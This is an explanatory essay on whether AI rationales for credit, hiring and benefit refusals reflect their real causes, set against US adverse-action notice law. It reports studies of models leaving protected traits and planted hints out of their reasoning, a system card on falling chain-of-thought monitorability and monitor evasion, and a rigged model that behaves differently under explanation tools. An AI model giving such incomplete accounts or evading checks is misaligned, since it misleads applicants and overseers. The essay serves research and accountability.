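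Whether a model cites a feature can depend on the task. With Gemma 3 12B, good English gave loan applicants a 3.5-point advantage, but the model cited it in 1 percent of flipped pairs. In hiring, the advantage was 21.5 points, and the model cited good English 79 percent of the time. One possible explanation is that employers ordinarily want fluent English, but it would be odd for a lender to require it.

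Models also differ in how often they mention race. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related feature in 6 percent of its ordinary responses, and Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5 percent. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The study counts such disclaimers as mentions, which takes the feature off its list of hidden factors even if the disclaimers are false.

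A model can also overstate a factor's influence. In *Whose Alignment?* (2026), Claude rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 percent of credit cases, but a statistical analysis of the decisions showed that the models gave protected traits less weight than the organisation's past decisions had. A rationale that names a protected trait therefore does not prove that the trait drove the decision, which is a further reason to doubt McMahon's inference that ChatGPT had flagged grants "solely because" of race.

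### The earlier experiments with planted hints

Researchers first measured such omissions with multiple-choice exam questions. They added a hint that pointed to a particular answer, selected the cases where a model switched to that answer, and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Turpin and colleagues established the approach in 2023, when they showed that hints could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations.

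Later studies used hints to test reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Anthropic's 2025 study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of the cases where it changed the model's answer. In the same year, Chua and Evans reported 59 percent for reasoning models, compared with 7 percent for other models.

That improvement may not extend to loan decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model built on the same base. Both cited about 97 percent of the features that significantly influenced their loan decisions, and each left three unmentioned. A hint is an explicit statement in the prompt, so a model may report it more easily than a preference it acquired in training.

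*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) is the broadest test with hints. It gave 498 questions to twelve open-weight reasoning models (models anyone can download and run) and used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's formatting and a supposedly stolen answer key. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models and depended little on model size.

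How often the models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the type of hint. They acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time and the professor's opinion 53.9 percent of the time. The rate was lowest, at 35.5 percent, when the prompt told them they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

Young also compared the models' working text with the final answers that a user would read. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the working texts and 28.6 percent of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, it appeared in 93 percent of the working texts and none of the final answers. If Briggs's lender saved only the two sentences that followed the decision, it may have discarded the text most likely to mention his address.

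These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young mainly used another language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint, which gave an overall rate of 69.7 percent. A second procedure, which accepted certain key phrases as sufficient, gave 82.6 percent. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8 percent where Anthropic's study had found 39, and he attributes the gap partly to his more explicit hints and a more generous definition. An expert who quotes a single "faithfulness rate" in court should expect questions about how it was defined.

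### The case that omission is not unfaithfulness

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) accept that models leave out hints that influenced their answers, but reject the usual conclusion that the stated reasoning is therefore unfaithful. A model's answer comes from an enormous number of parallel calculations, and any written account has to leave most of them out. In their view, a text that omits one influence may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They argue only that a missing hint isn't enough to prove unfaithfulness, not that all reasoning is faithful.

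Researchers took reasoning that had failed the hint test and applied other measures of faithfulness. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the reasoning had contributed to the answer. In many settings, more than 20 percent of the supposedly unfaithful texts passed, and the share reached 72 percent for one larger model with one kind of hint. In another, they altered the model so that it "unlearned" a single step of the reasoning, then checked whether its answer changed. For one small model, at least half of the texts they could test had a step that affected the answer.

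Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models more chances to mention the hint by generating 128 responses to each question. They did not rely on longer responses because a model can stop early. They then estimated the probability that at least one of *k* responses would acknowledge the hint. With a professor's opinion as the hint, this probability reached almost 90 percent at 16 responses for one small model but stayed below 50 percent for the other two. They infer that the hint probably shaped the reasoning throughout but appeared in the text only some of the time.

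This measure supports a lender's case less than the headline figure suggests. If each response had a 13 percent chance of acknowledging the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 percent. Briggs received only one letter, and a rate of almost 90 percent across 16 responses is compatible with an 87 percent chance that any single response omits the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava respond to the objection that they are picking out lucky responses. They argue that if luck explained their results, every kind of hint should have appeared more often as the models generated more responses. Yet other hints, such as an answer in the question's formatting, hardly appeared in the small models' reasoning however many responses they generated. This argument is only partly convincing, because a hint that a model almost never mentions would show little increase even if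 luck were the explanation.

The researchers' best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the written reasoning. Suppose a model gives an answer a 20 percent probability when there is no hint. The researchers add the hint but keep the original reasoning, and the probability rises to 35 percent, so the direct effect is 15 points. They then remove the hint and insert the reasoning the model wrote when it had seen the hint, although that reasoning never mentions the hint. The probability is now 40 percent, 20 points above the original, so the indirect effect is 20 points.

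In the real experiments that used a professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect, meaning the part of the hint's influence that passes through the written reasoning, was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger varied. Reasoning that never mentioned the hint still carried part of its influence, so it wasn't purely a justification written after the fact.

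The study used a language model to check whether texts acknowledged the hint. Only 36 percent of the texts it marked as doing so really did, and it found only 31 percent of those that did. The results from the alternative measures held up when the researchers kept only texts that contained none of the hint's words. All of the questions tested general knowledge and reasoning, so nobody has yet shown that the same pattern holds for loans.

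### What the reply means for a discrimination claim

If Zaman and Srivastava are right, the lender can say that the reasoning about debt in its model's rationale may have moved the model towards "decline". This would be a fair answer to anyone who argued that the rationale was worthless because it omitted something.

It doesn't answer Briggs, because his address could have changed the decision by altering how the model reasoned about his debts. In the janitor's case, the suspicion of fraud may well have caused the refusal, as the text indicates. But the model suspected fraud when the application described him as Caucasian and not when it described him as African American. A mediation analysis might show that the trait affected the decision entirely through the stated reason. The reason would then be part of how the discrimination happened, and a court would have no grounds to treat it as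 a separate, innocent explanation.

The reply also undermines the lender's possible defence that the model would have mentioned the address if it had mattered, because Zaman and Srivastava argue that explanations routinely leave out things that mattered. The two sides of this debate disagree about the word "unfaithful", but neither gives a court grounds to read a rationale as a complete list of causes.

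### Ordinary use and newer models

Similar omissions occur in ordinary use, not just in artificial tests with hints or rewritten applications. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected responses, mostly to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts and ran them again to find the cause. One model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two labels in the code without changing what it did, the model made the error in 1 of 30. Among reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought.

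They also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity would help another AI system predict which edits would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone, so parties to a dispute shouldn't expect much from such tools yet.

There is less evidence on models from the second half of 2026, and it doesn't concern loans or hiring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well overseers can monitor the model through its chain of thought. OpenAI says its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade them. A lender wouldn't give that instruction, so the result doesn't show that Astra leaves more out when it explains an ordinary loan decision. It does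 count against assuming that newer models will give more complete reasons.

### How much a rationale's silence proves

The citation rates can be used to estimate how strongly a rationale's omission of a factor suggests that the factor had no effect. Suppose a court thinks it equally likely that religion did or did not affect a refusal by Claude Sonnet 4. The rationale would almost certainly not cite religion if it had no effect, and would still omit it about 88 percent of the time if it did, given the 12.4 percent citation rate. After reading a rationale that doesn't cite religion, the court should therefore lower its estimate that religion had an effect from 50 percent to about 47. For ethnicity, with a citation rate of 1.7 percent, the estimate would barely change.

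A factor's absence from the stated reasoning is stronger evidence that it didn't affect the decision if the model usually mentions that factor when it matters. In hiring, the reasoning cited good English 79 percent of the time, so the same calculation lowers the estimated chance that an unmentioned factor affected the decision from 50 percent to about 17. A lender could therefore argue that its own model reliably mentions an applicant's neighbourhood whenever the neighbourhood matters, but it would need test results to support this. The figures for religion and ethnicity don't give a general rate for every model and trait, because the researchers had already identified those features as rarely mentioned.

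The model's sentence about debt doesn't mention where Briggs lives. That omission is weak evidence that his address played no part in the refusal. Briggs can't use it as evidence that his address did play a part, because a model that ignored his address would also have left it out.

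## Credit denials: the US duty to give the actual principal reasons

A US lender that refuses an application for credit must tell the applicant its actual principal reasons. If the lender refused Briggs because of his address but its letter mentioned only his debts, it may have broken the law by sending that letter, whether or not anyone meant to discriminate.

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and extended it in 1976 to race, religion, age and other grounds. The 1976 amendments also introduced the right to a statement of reasons, which is now in section 1691(d) of the official text on govinfo. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains.

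### What the notice must contain

The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the outcome. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* normally requires the lender to put a refusal in writing, in an adverse action notice. The notice must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant that he can have them if he asks within 60 days. A lender can't satisfy the rule by writing that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed the qualifying score.

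The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system, it may cite only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must give the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even when the link to creditworthiness is unclear. A lender whose model refused people because their employer's name was in capital letters would therefore have to state that reason in the letter.

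The comment is otherwise lenient. It doesn't require a specific number of reasons, though it states that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

That leniency could hide the influence of religion on a decision. The model described earlier treated the same debt ratio as disqualifying in one file and acceptable in another that differed only in a sentence about religion. If the notice to the refused applicant cited "debt-to-income ratio", it would name a factor the model did consider, and the lender could add that it had no duty to explain how the ratio counted. The applicant would answer that religion was also a principal reason, if changing it changed the result, and that the lender had left it out.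 He has the better argument on the wording of the comment, but he could make it only if somebody had run the model on the other version of the file.

It is also unclear which part of the comment covers a language model. Regulation B treats a lender's method as "judgmental" unless it is a statistically sound scoring system built from data on past applicants. A general-purpose model that processes a file and returns "decline" may not qualify as a scoring system. For judgmental systems, the reasons must relate to what the person making the decision actually reviewed. On that reading, "debt-to-income ratio" is accurate in Briggs's case, because the loan officer had two sentences about debt on the screen for twelve seconds.

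This would be a strange result, because a lender could make any notice accurate by showing an employee the model's reasons and nothing else. Under the comment on mixed systems, which gives a better answer, a lender that combines scoring with human judgement must take its reasons from the component that the applicant failed. Briggs failed at the model stage, and the officer only confirmed that result.

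### A second list of reasons, and how long the file survives

Briggs may find a second list of reasons in the same envelope. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a lender that used a credit score in refusing him must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries about his credit is one of them. These factors explain the score but not how the lender used it, and under the CFPB comment, listing them doesn't satisfy ECOA. According to the FCRA text on govinfo, the lender must also state that the credit bureau did not make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. A language model that drafts the letter from the whole file could easily merge the two lists, for example by giving "high card balances" as a reason for the refusal when it was only a reason for the score.

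The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires the lender to keep its records on an application for 25 months after it notifies the applicant. The period is 12 months for most business credit, which could apply if Briggs wanted the van for his own business. The lender must keep the application, the notice, the statement of reasons, any written complaint of discrimination from the applicant, and any other recorded information "used in evaluating the application". If the lender learns that it is under investigation, or receives notice of a lawsuit under the Act, it must keep the file until the matter ends.

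Whether "used in evaluating" covers the model's rationale depends on when the model wrote it and who read it. A chain of thought that preceded "decline" was arguably part of the evaluation, and so were the two sentences on the loan officer's screen if he relied on them. But if the model wrote its reasons after the answer, only to fill the letter, the lender could argue that it used them to explain the decision and not to evaluate the application. It would then have to keep the sentence it sent to Briggs, but perhaps not the one it left out about "limited capacity for further borrowing".

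The wording is broader for existing accounts. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit must keep any recorded information "concerning the adverse action", which plainly covers a rationale. Nothing in the rule explains why new applicants are treated differently. Most likely, its drafters were not thinking about machine-written reasons.

An older comment widens the gap by allowing a lender that decides mechanically, using only data entered into a computer system, to comply by keeping that data. That is enough for a simple scorecard, because anyone with the data and the scorecard can recalculate the result. The data is much less useful if the lender used a language model that the supplier has since replaced. ECOA gives applicants five years to sue, so the lender could lawfully delete Briggs's file almost three years before his time ran out, if he had neither sued nor prompted an investigation.

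### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

The CFPB once gave direct guidance on AI. In Circular 2022-03, it said that a lender can't excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. Circular 2023-03 covered the checklist of common reasons on the sample notice in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. Proper use of the form satisfies the duty, but the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest item when the true reason wasn't listed.

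The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with much of its other guidance. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation. The circulars had explained an existing duty, so a lender that sends inaccurate reasons still breaks the rule. Applicants lost a plain statement of the duty that they could quote, and the agency is probably less interested in enforcing that duty.

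The CFPB made a larger change in a rule issued on April 22, 2026, which removed the "effects test" from Regulation B effective July 21, 2026. Under that test, also called disparate-impact liability and recognised in the regulation since 1977, a practice that harmed a protected group more than others could be unlawful without any intent to discriminate, unless the lender could justify it. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), neutral criteria are now a problem only if they serve as proxies for protected traits "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis.

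The Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May. They argue that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, and that the Supreme Court read the same words in employment law to cover effects. They add that Congress failed to pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have confined the Act to intentional discrimination. The CFPB says the best reading of the text doesn't authorise claims based on effects. According to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB, because ECOA lacks the language that usually supports such claims.

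The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending, so it is in force. The last brief is due on January 12, 2027. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another challenge, in federal court in Massachusetts. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Neither court had ruled by early December 2026.

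Under the old effects test, Briggs could have shown that the model's treatment of addresses led to more refusals of Black applicants, and the lender would have had to justify it. He now has to show that someone intended the address to stand in for race, and if the model picked up the pattern in training, there may be no such person. His complaint about the notice doesn't depend on intent or on the effects test. It may now be the easier claim to prove for an applicant with an unexplained refusal and an expert who can re-run the model.

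### How a score becomes a reason

A conventional scoring model outputs a number, which the lender has to turn into reasons. The CFPB comment approves two methods, both of which compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The comment also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

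Suppose Briggs's lender had used a scorecard with four factors and a pass mark of 60. He scores 56.

| Factor | Briggs | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 12 | 20 | 17 |
| Time in current job | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Bank balance | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Payment history | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 56 | 61 | 71 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, Briggs is 8 points behind on his debt ratio and 2 behind on his bank balance. Compared with all applicants, he is 5 points behind on the debt ratio and 10 behind on the bank balance. A lender that gives a single reason would therefore write "debt-to-income ratio" under one approved method and "bank balance" under the other. Both letters would honestly and accurately report a factor that the system scored.

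Sending two reasons would remove the difference here, since debt and balance are the top two either way. That is a practical argument against one-reason letters like the one Briggs received. A court might also ask whether the lender chose its method before the refusal. If it chose the average afterwards, it could have picked one that kept an awkward factor out of the letter.

Feature attribution extends this comparison to more complicated models. The scorecard adds points, so an attribution method that used the near-pass average as its reference would return the same gaps as the table. But in many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method for such models, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues examine the method in detail.

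The method first groups related inputs into factors that a lender could name in a letter, so that several measures of credit history become one factor. It then starts from a reference profile of an approved applicant and changes the factors, one at a time, to the refused applicant's values, recording how much each change raises the predicted risk. The order of the changes can affect these amounts, so the method averages each factor's amount over every possible order. These averages are called Shapley values, from a game theory formula for dividing a joint gain among players, and they add up to the difference between the two risk scores. The factors with the largest values become the principal reasons.

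Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which this could go wrong. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A past delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. If the method changes the history first, the score stays the same, and the method then assigns all 4 points to credit use. If it changes credit use first, it assigns all 4 to the history. Averaging the two orders gives each of these factors 2 points, so a notice with room for two reasons will name the delinquency and the inquiries.

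Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would cut the score by 4, more than correcting the delinquency or the inquiries. If the bank got the credit-use figure wrong, the notice would give the applicant no cause to check it. A lender could reasonably rank factors by how much each correction would help, and its notice would then name the history and the credit use. The two notices would share no reasons, so a second line in the letter doesn't solve the problem this time.

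Ranking by single corrections can miss factors whose effects overlap. Suppose a model adds a penalty of 4 if the applicant has a short history, heavy credit use, or both. For an applicant with both, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so this rule would assign zero to each factor. The Shapley method would still assign 2 to each.

Neither method approved in the comment covers models whose factors interact, because both assume that each factor has its own points. A lender using such a model must argue that its results are "substantially similar" to those of a method that may have no clear equivalent for that model.

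### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

An expert may not be able to settle the matter by measuring which notice was more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures of faithfulness in a common form and found that they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

Two of the measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can give opposite results for the same explanation. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's support for its answer falls when the factors named in the explanation are removed. Sufficiency is how well that support holds up when only those factors are kept. Consider a model that refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 40 or a missed payment in the past year, and an applicant with both. The lender's notice names only the debt ratio. If an expert resets the missed payment to a clean record, the model still refuses, so the notice fully passes the sufficiency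 test. If the expert resets the debt ratio instead, the model still refuses because of the missed payment, so the notice completely fails the comprehensiveness test.

According to the paper, such measures differ in up to three respects: which altered files they compare with the original, what they count as a good result, and how they combine the comparisons into one number. It attributes the disagreement to "faithful" being an incomplete requirement. An explanation must be true of the model, but a list of factors doesn't specify what is being claimed about them. It could mean that the decision depended on these factors, that they were enough to produce it, or that they accounted for the largest shares of it. An expert can't check the claim until someone decides which meaning applies.

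The paper concludes that some measures are better than others, because the purpose of an explanation can settle some of the choices. It tests this on the Wells Fargo method, starting with the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, which favours a comparison with someone close to the approval threshold. One of the CFPB's two approved methods makes that comparison. The notice's educational purpose favours it too, since applicants learn more from the standard they missed than from the finances of an ideal borrower. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

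This is persuasive, but the CFPB also approves comparison with the average of all applicants, which may be far from the approval cutoff, as in Briggs's scorecard. The notice rules support the near-pass reference but don't require it, and a lender that used the all-applicant average would have a good defence.

The paper finds no such guidance on interacting factors. The rules forbid a lender to omit a principal reason but don't specify how to divide an effect that two factors produce together. Dividing the effect between them avoids counting it twice, but ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone better serves an applicant who wants to find errors. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. They also exclude decisions in which a human intervenes, as the loan officer at least formally did in Briggs's case.

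To complete an allegation that the notice was unfaithful, Briggs's lawyer should therefore tell the court which claim the notice makes and which comparison shows it to be false. The strongest allegation is that the model would have approved the same file with a different address. If so, the address made a difference on its own, and no dispute about how to divide joint effects can explain why the notice omitted it.

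### When a language model writes the notice or makes the decision

If a lender uses a language model only to turn attribution results into readable sentences, the law treats the model like any other drafting tool. The risk is that the model adds a reason the system didn't use. Suppose the scorecard doesn't include time in the current job, but the drafting model has the whole application and writes that Briggs's "short employment history" counted against him. That reason is believable, but giving it breaks the rule because the system never scored it. Lenders can reduce the risk by giving the drafting model only the selected factors and using ordinary software to reject any letter that mentions another one.

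The problem is harder if the language model makes the decision. A scorecard has a fixed list of inputs with known weights, whereas Briggs's file was a long text. The model processed all of it, and nobody can tell by inspection which parts affected the decision.

An expert could apply the Wells Fargo approach by replacing parts of the text. With ten factors, the exact calculation needs the model's result for every combination of original and replaced values, which is 2¹⁰ or 1,024 versions of the file. Because a language model can give different results for the same file, the expert would have to run each version repeatedly to estimate how often it leads to a refusal. Twenty runs of each version would make 20,480 runs in total. Sampling some of the combinations would take fewer runs and give an approximation. But many of the combinations would be odd, such as a roofer with a surgeon's salary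 and a student's bank statements, and the model's results on such files may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

An easier alternative is to ask the model for its reasons and print them in the notice. The notice will often be accurate, but the factors that models left unmentioned in the loan and hiring experiments were mostly protected traits, and the notice duty exists partly to expose such reasons. Shanklin and colleagues quote the legislative history, according to which the deterrent against discrimination works "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of the applicant's neighbourhood must either admit it or invent a reason, and knowing this may make the officer reconsider. If a model supplies an innocuous sentence about debt for every refusal, nobody at the lender has to make that choice.

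Some machine-written reasons would fail without any experiment. The "Other" that some models gave in the mortgage audit, for instance, isn't specific.

A lender that sent an inaccurate notice might plead mistake. Regulation B excuses an inadvertent error in a notice if it was mechanical, electronic or clerical and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. A model's misstatement of the reasons might count as an electronic error. But a lender that had never checked whether the model's stated reasons matched the model's behaviour would struggle to show that it had such procedures, especially now that researchers have published many examples of mismatches.

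### Explanations that a lender can steer

A dishonest lender could design a model so that the standard tools explain it wrongly. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) demonstrated this. LIME and SHAP both feed a model altered copies of a file and observe the results, but many of these copies look unlike any real application. The paper's model used a detector to tell the difference, then discriminated when the file looked real and followed a harmless rule when it looked artificial.

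In one test, on records of German borrowers, the hidden rule decided by sex alone. The harmless rule used the size of loan payments relative to income, and the tools often reported that as the leading factor. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP. Briggs's letter raises a similar concern, because the seemingly legitimate ratio it cites may be hiding another reason.

This kind of fraud takes deliberate work and leaves evidence in the code, so a lender would run a serious risk of being caught in discovery. It also depends on the test files looking artificial. If an expert took Briggs's actual application and replaced his address with another real one, the detector would have very little basis for flagging the file as a test.

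*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) argues that a company doesn't need any such trick, because it can choose the explanation method, the reference and the settings. Different choices give different explanations, and for a complex model there may be no agreed truth to check them against. A company will tend to pick an explanation that is hard to contest when its interests are opposed to those of the person it refused. As the scorecard with two averages shows, this could take little effort.

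The argument is strongest when the applicant gets only the explanation. ECOA limits the lender's freedom somewhat, because it names acceptable methods and forbids leaving out a principal reason. An applicant who sues can also demand the settings and ask why the lender chose them. Bordt and colleagues answered a similar point by noting that an examiner with enough access to check the explanations could examine the model's decisions directly. They are right, and this is a good reason to treat the notice as the lender's claim about its decision and look elsewhere for proof.

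### Using a model that explains itself

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using an interpretable model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also denied that simple models are usually less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful variables, such as income and missed payments, a short list of rules or a scorecard is often as accurate as a complex model. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to explain a black-box model for home-equity credit. Rudin's team submitted a transparent model instead and reported accuracy close to that of the best black boxes.

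The usual reply is, first, that an imperfect explanation may still be good enough, because ECOA requires the principal reasons and not the whole calculation. An explanation can miss many small influences and still identify the two large ones correctly. In 2023, the research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford researchers tested explanation tools on credit models. They found that some tools could identify features that mattered to refusals, though quality varied and no tool was best for every purpose. The second part of the reply is that where a complex model predicts better, perhaps because it can use the detail in a year of bank transactions, insisting on a scorecard means refusing some people who would have repaid.

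Rudin's argument looks stronger for ordinary consumer loans than for most other uses of AI, since the data are mostly numbers in labelled fields. It is weaker if the lender uses free text. A language model could convert Briggs's transactions into a "spending stability" score and pass it to a transparent scorecard. The scorecard would then list "spending stability" as the reason for a refusal. It would be easy to check how the scorecard used the score, but not how the language model produced it.

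Even a transparent model doesn't guarantee an accurate letter, as a case from Massachusetts illustrates.

### Massachusetts and Earnest Operations

Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The terms are in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement that takes the place of a lawsuit. Earnest denied all the allegations in it, and no court decided whether they were true.

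Several of the state's allegations concern the company's adverse action notices. When employees turned down an application by hand, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The state alleged that some versions of the menu lacked educational factors that the company's models used, such as the school's rank, the type of degree and the average default rate of the school's borrowers. Employees who couldn't find the true reason picked another.

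Omitting the default rate was sensitive because the state alleged that its use in refinancing decisions, a practice that ended in September 2017, had penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. An applicant denied because of the default rate could have received a letter that gave only other reasons.

The refinancing model at that stage was a scorecard with variables and weights chosen by people, largely the kind of interpretable model Rudin favors. If the allegations are right, the company had the information, but the letter did not include it.

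Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. The state alleged that this model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, leaving an employee to work out, "without insight" into the answer, why the underwriting model had declined the application. A language model that drafts a denial letter from only the application and the outcome is in the same position. Earnest's older system was better in one respect, because someone could see when it had not produced a reason, whereas a language model would probably have written a fluent one anyway.

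Using the menu as evidence also requires no experiment. An investigator could compare the permitted reasons with the factors in the model, and the notices could not accurately report any factor missing from the menu. The same comparison would work for a lender that restricts its language model to approved phrases.

Massachusetts brought these claims under its own consumer protection law and treated the breach of ECOA as an unfair practice. Other states with similar laws could do the same, whatever the CFPB enforces. The 2026 rule may weaken future allegations like the one about default rates where they depend on ECOA's effects test, but it left the notice requirements in place.

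Under the settlement, Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for underwriting, and must be able to check the accuracy of each reason on every individual notice. It must keep documentation of its algorithmic decisions for four years, nearly twice the federal period. For each application, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction and a record of how it used that prediction. It must also keep a separate inventory of its models, with their parameters and dates of use. If Briggs's lender had worked under those terms, his expert could still have found the file and identified the model three years after the refusal. By then, Regulation B would have let the lender delete both the application and the letter.

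## Benefit denials: true reasons that leave the applicant refused again

A refusal letter can give a true reason and still mislead the applicant about what to do next. This happens when two or more rules would each be enough to refuse the application, but the letter mentions only one. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, measured how often language models write explanations like this. Fixed rules made the decisions in that study, so the cause of each refusal was certain, whereas in Briggs's case it is in doubt.

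In one test case, a family applying for public housing has net assets over the limit and also owns a home it could live in. Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, received the rules and the application, and wrote that the family's assets exceeded "the permitted limit of $100,000". It cited the correct regulation. But if the family gets its assets below the limit and applies again, the agency will refuse it again, this time because of the home.

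The rules come from a federal regulation, published on the government's eCFR site. The regulation bars a family whose net assets exceed $100,000, a figure adjusted yearly for inflation, or that owns suitable real property it has the legal authority to sell. Either fact alone is enough for a refusal, though the property rule has exceptions.

### When an explanation gives recourse

Recourse is a change the person could make that would reverse the decision. Arunkumar V's test for recourse starts with the rule system, which takes the facts in an application and returns an approval or a refusal. A "reason" is a minimal set of facts that guarantees refusal, whatever else the application contains. The family's assets are over the limit and it owns a suitable home, and each of these two facts is a reason by itself.

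An explanation gives recourse only if it cites at least one fact from every reason for the refusal. If it cites none of the facts in a reason, changing the cited facts leaves that reason intact, and the applicant is refused again. If it cites a fact from every reason, the uncited facts do not contain a complete reason, so some change to the cited facts would lead to approval.

The family could receive three explanations:

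- "Your assets exceed the limit." The family reduces its assets, keeps the home, and gets another refusal.
- "You own a home suitable for your family." It gives up the home, keeps its savings, and gets another refusal.
- "Your assets exceed the limit, and you own a suitable home." It deals with both and qualifies.

All three are true, but only the last gives recourse.

Some reasons consist of several facts. Under SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, one reason for refusal is that the applicant is a half-time student and doesn't meet a student exemption. Changing either fact removes that reason, so the explanation needs to cite only one of them. Reasons can also overlap. In one of the systems Arunkumar V tested, which controls access to software projects, the reasons for refusal share a fact about the user's role, so an explanation that gives any one reason in full includes that fact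 and is enough.

Changing the request itself doesn't count as recourse. A student who wants a Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, gains nothing from learning that she could have asked for a different kind of aid. A stricter version of the test also rules out changes that nobody could reasonably ask an applicant to make, such as a change of citizenship. Under that version, 86 percent of the possible public-housing refusals with several reasons left the applicant with no way to qualify, because of bars such as lifetime registration as a sex offender. Those applicants need to know that reducing their assets won't help. Arunkumar V didn't measure whether the models' explanations included this.

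### Correct explanations that don't help

Arunkumar V used seven rule systems, three for benefits (SNAP, public housing and federal student aid) and four for access to documents, software projects and computing resources. He reduced each system to a few facts with a few possible values, so that a computer could check every possible application. In six of the seven, for at least 95 percent of the refusals that had several reasons, no single true reason was enough for the applicant to avoid another refusal.

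He drew 60 refusals from each system, 30 with several reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420 cases. Eleven small models explained all of them, and nine larger ones explained only the 210 with several reasons. Each model answered every prompt five times, and the 20 models produced 141,750 explanations across all variations of the prompt. The standard prompt included the rules and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model listed the facts each explanation cited, and software worked out whether changing those facts could reverse the decision.

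He then asked whether a correctness check, which looked for a true reason for the refusal, would have identified the unhelpful explanations. For refusals with one reason, the check scored an explanation that offered recourse above one that didn't 93 percent of the time, counting ties as half. For refusals with several reasons, the figure was 49 percent, no better than chance. Most explanations passed the check whether or not they would have helped. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37 percent would have left the applicant refused.

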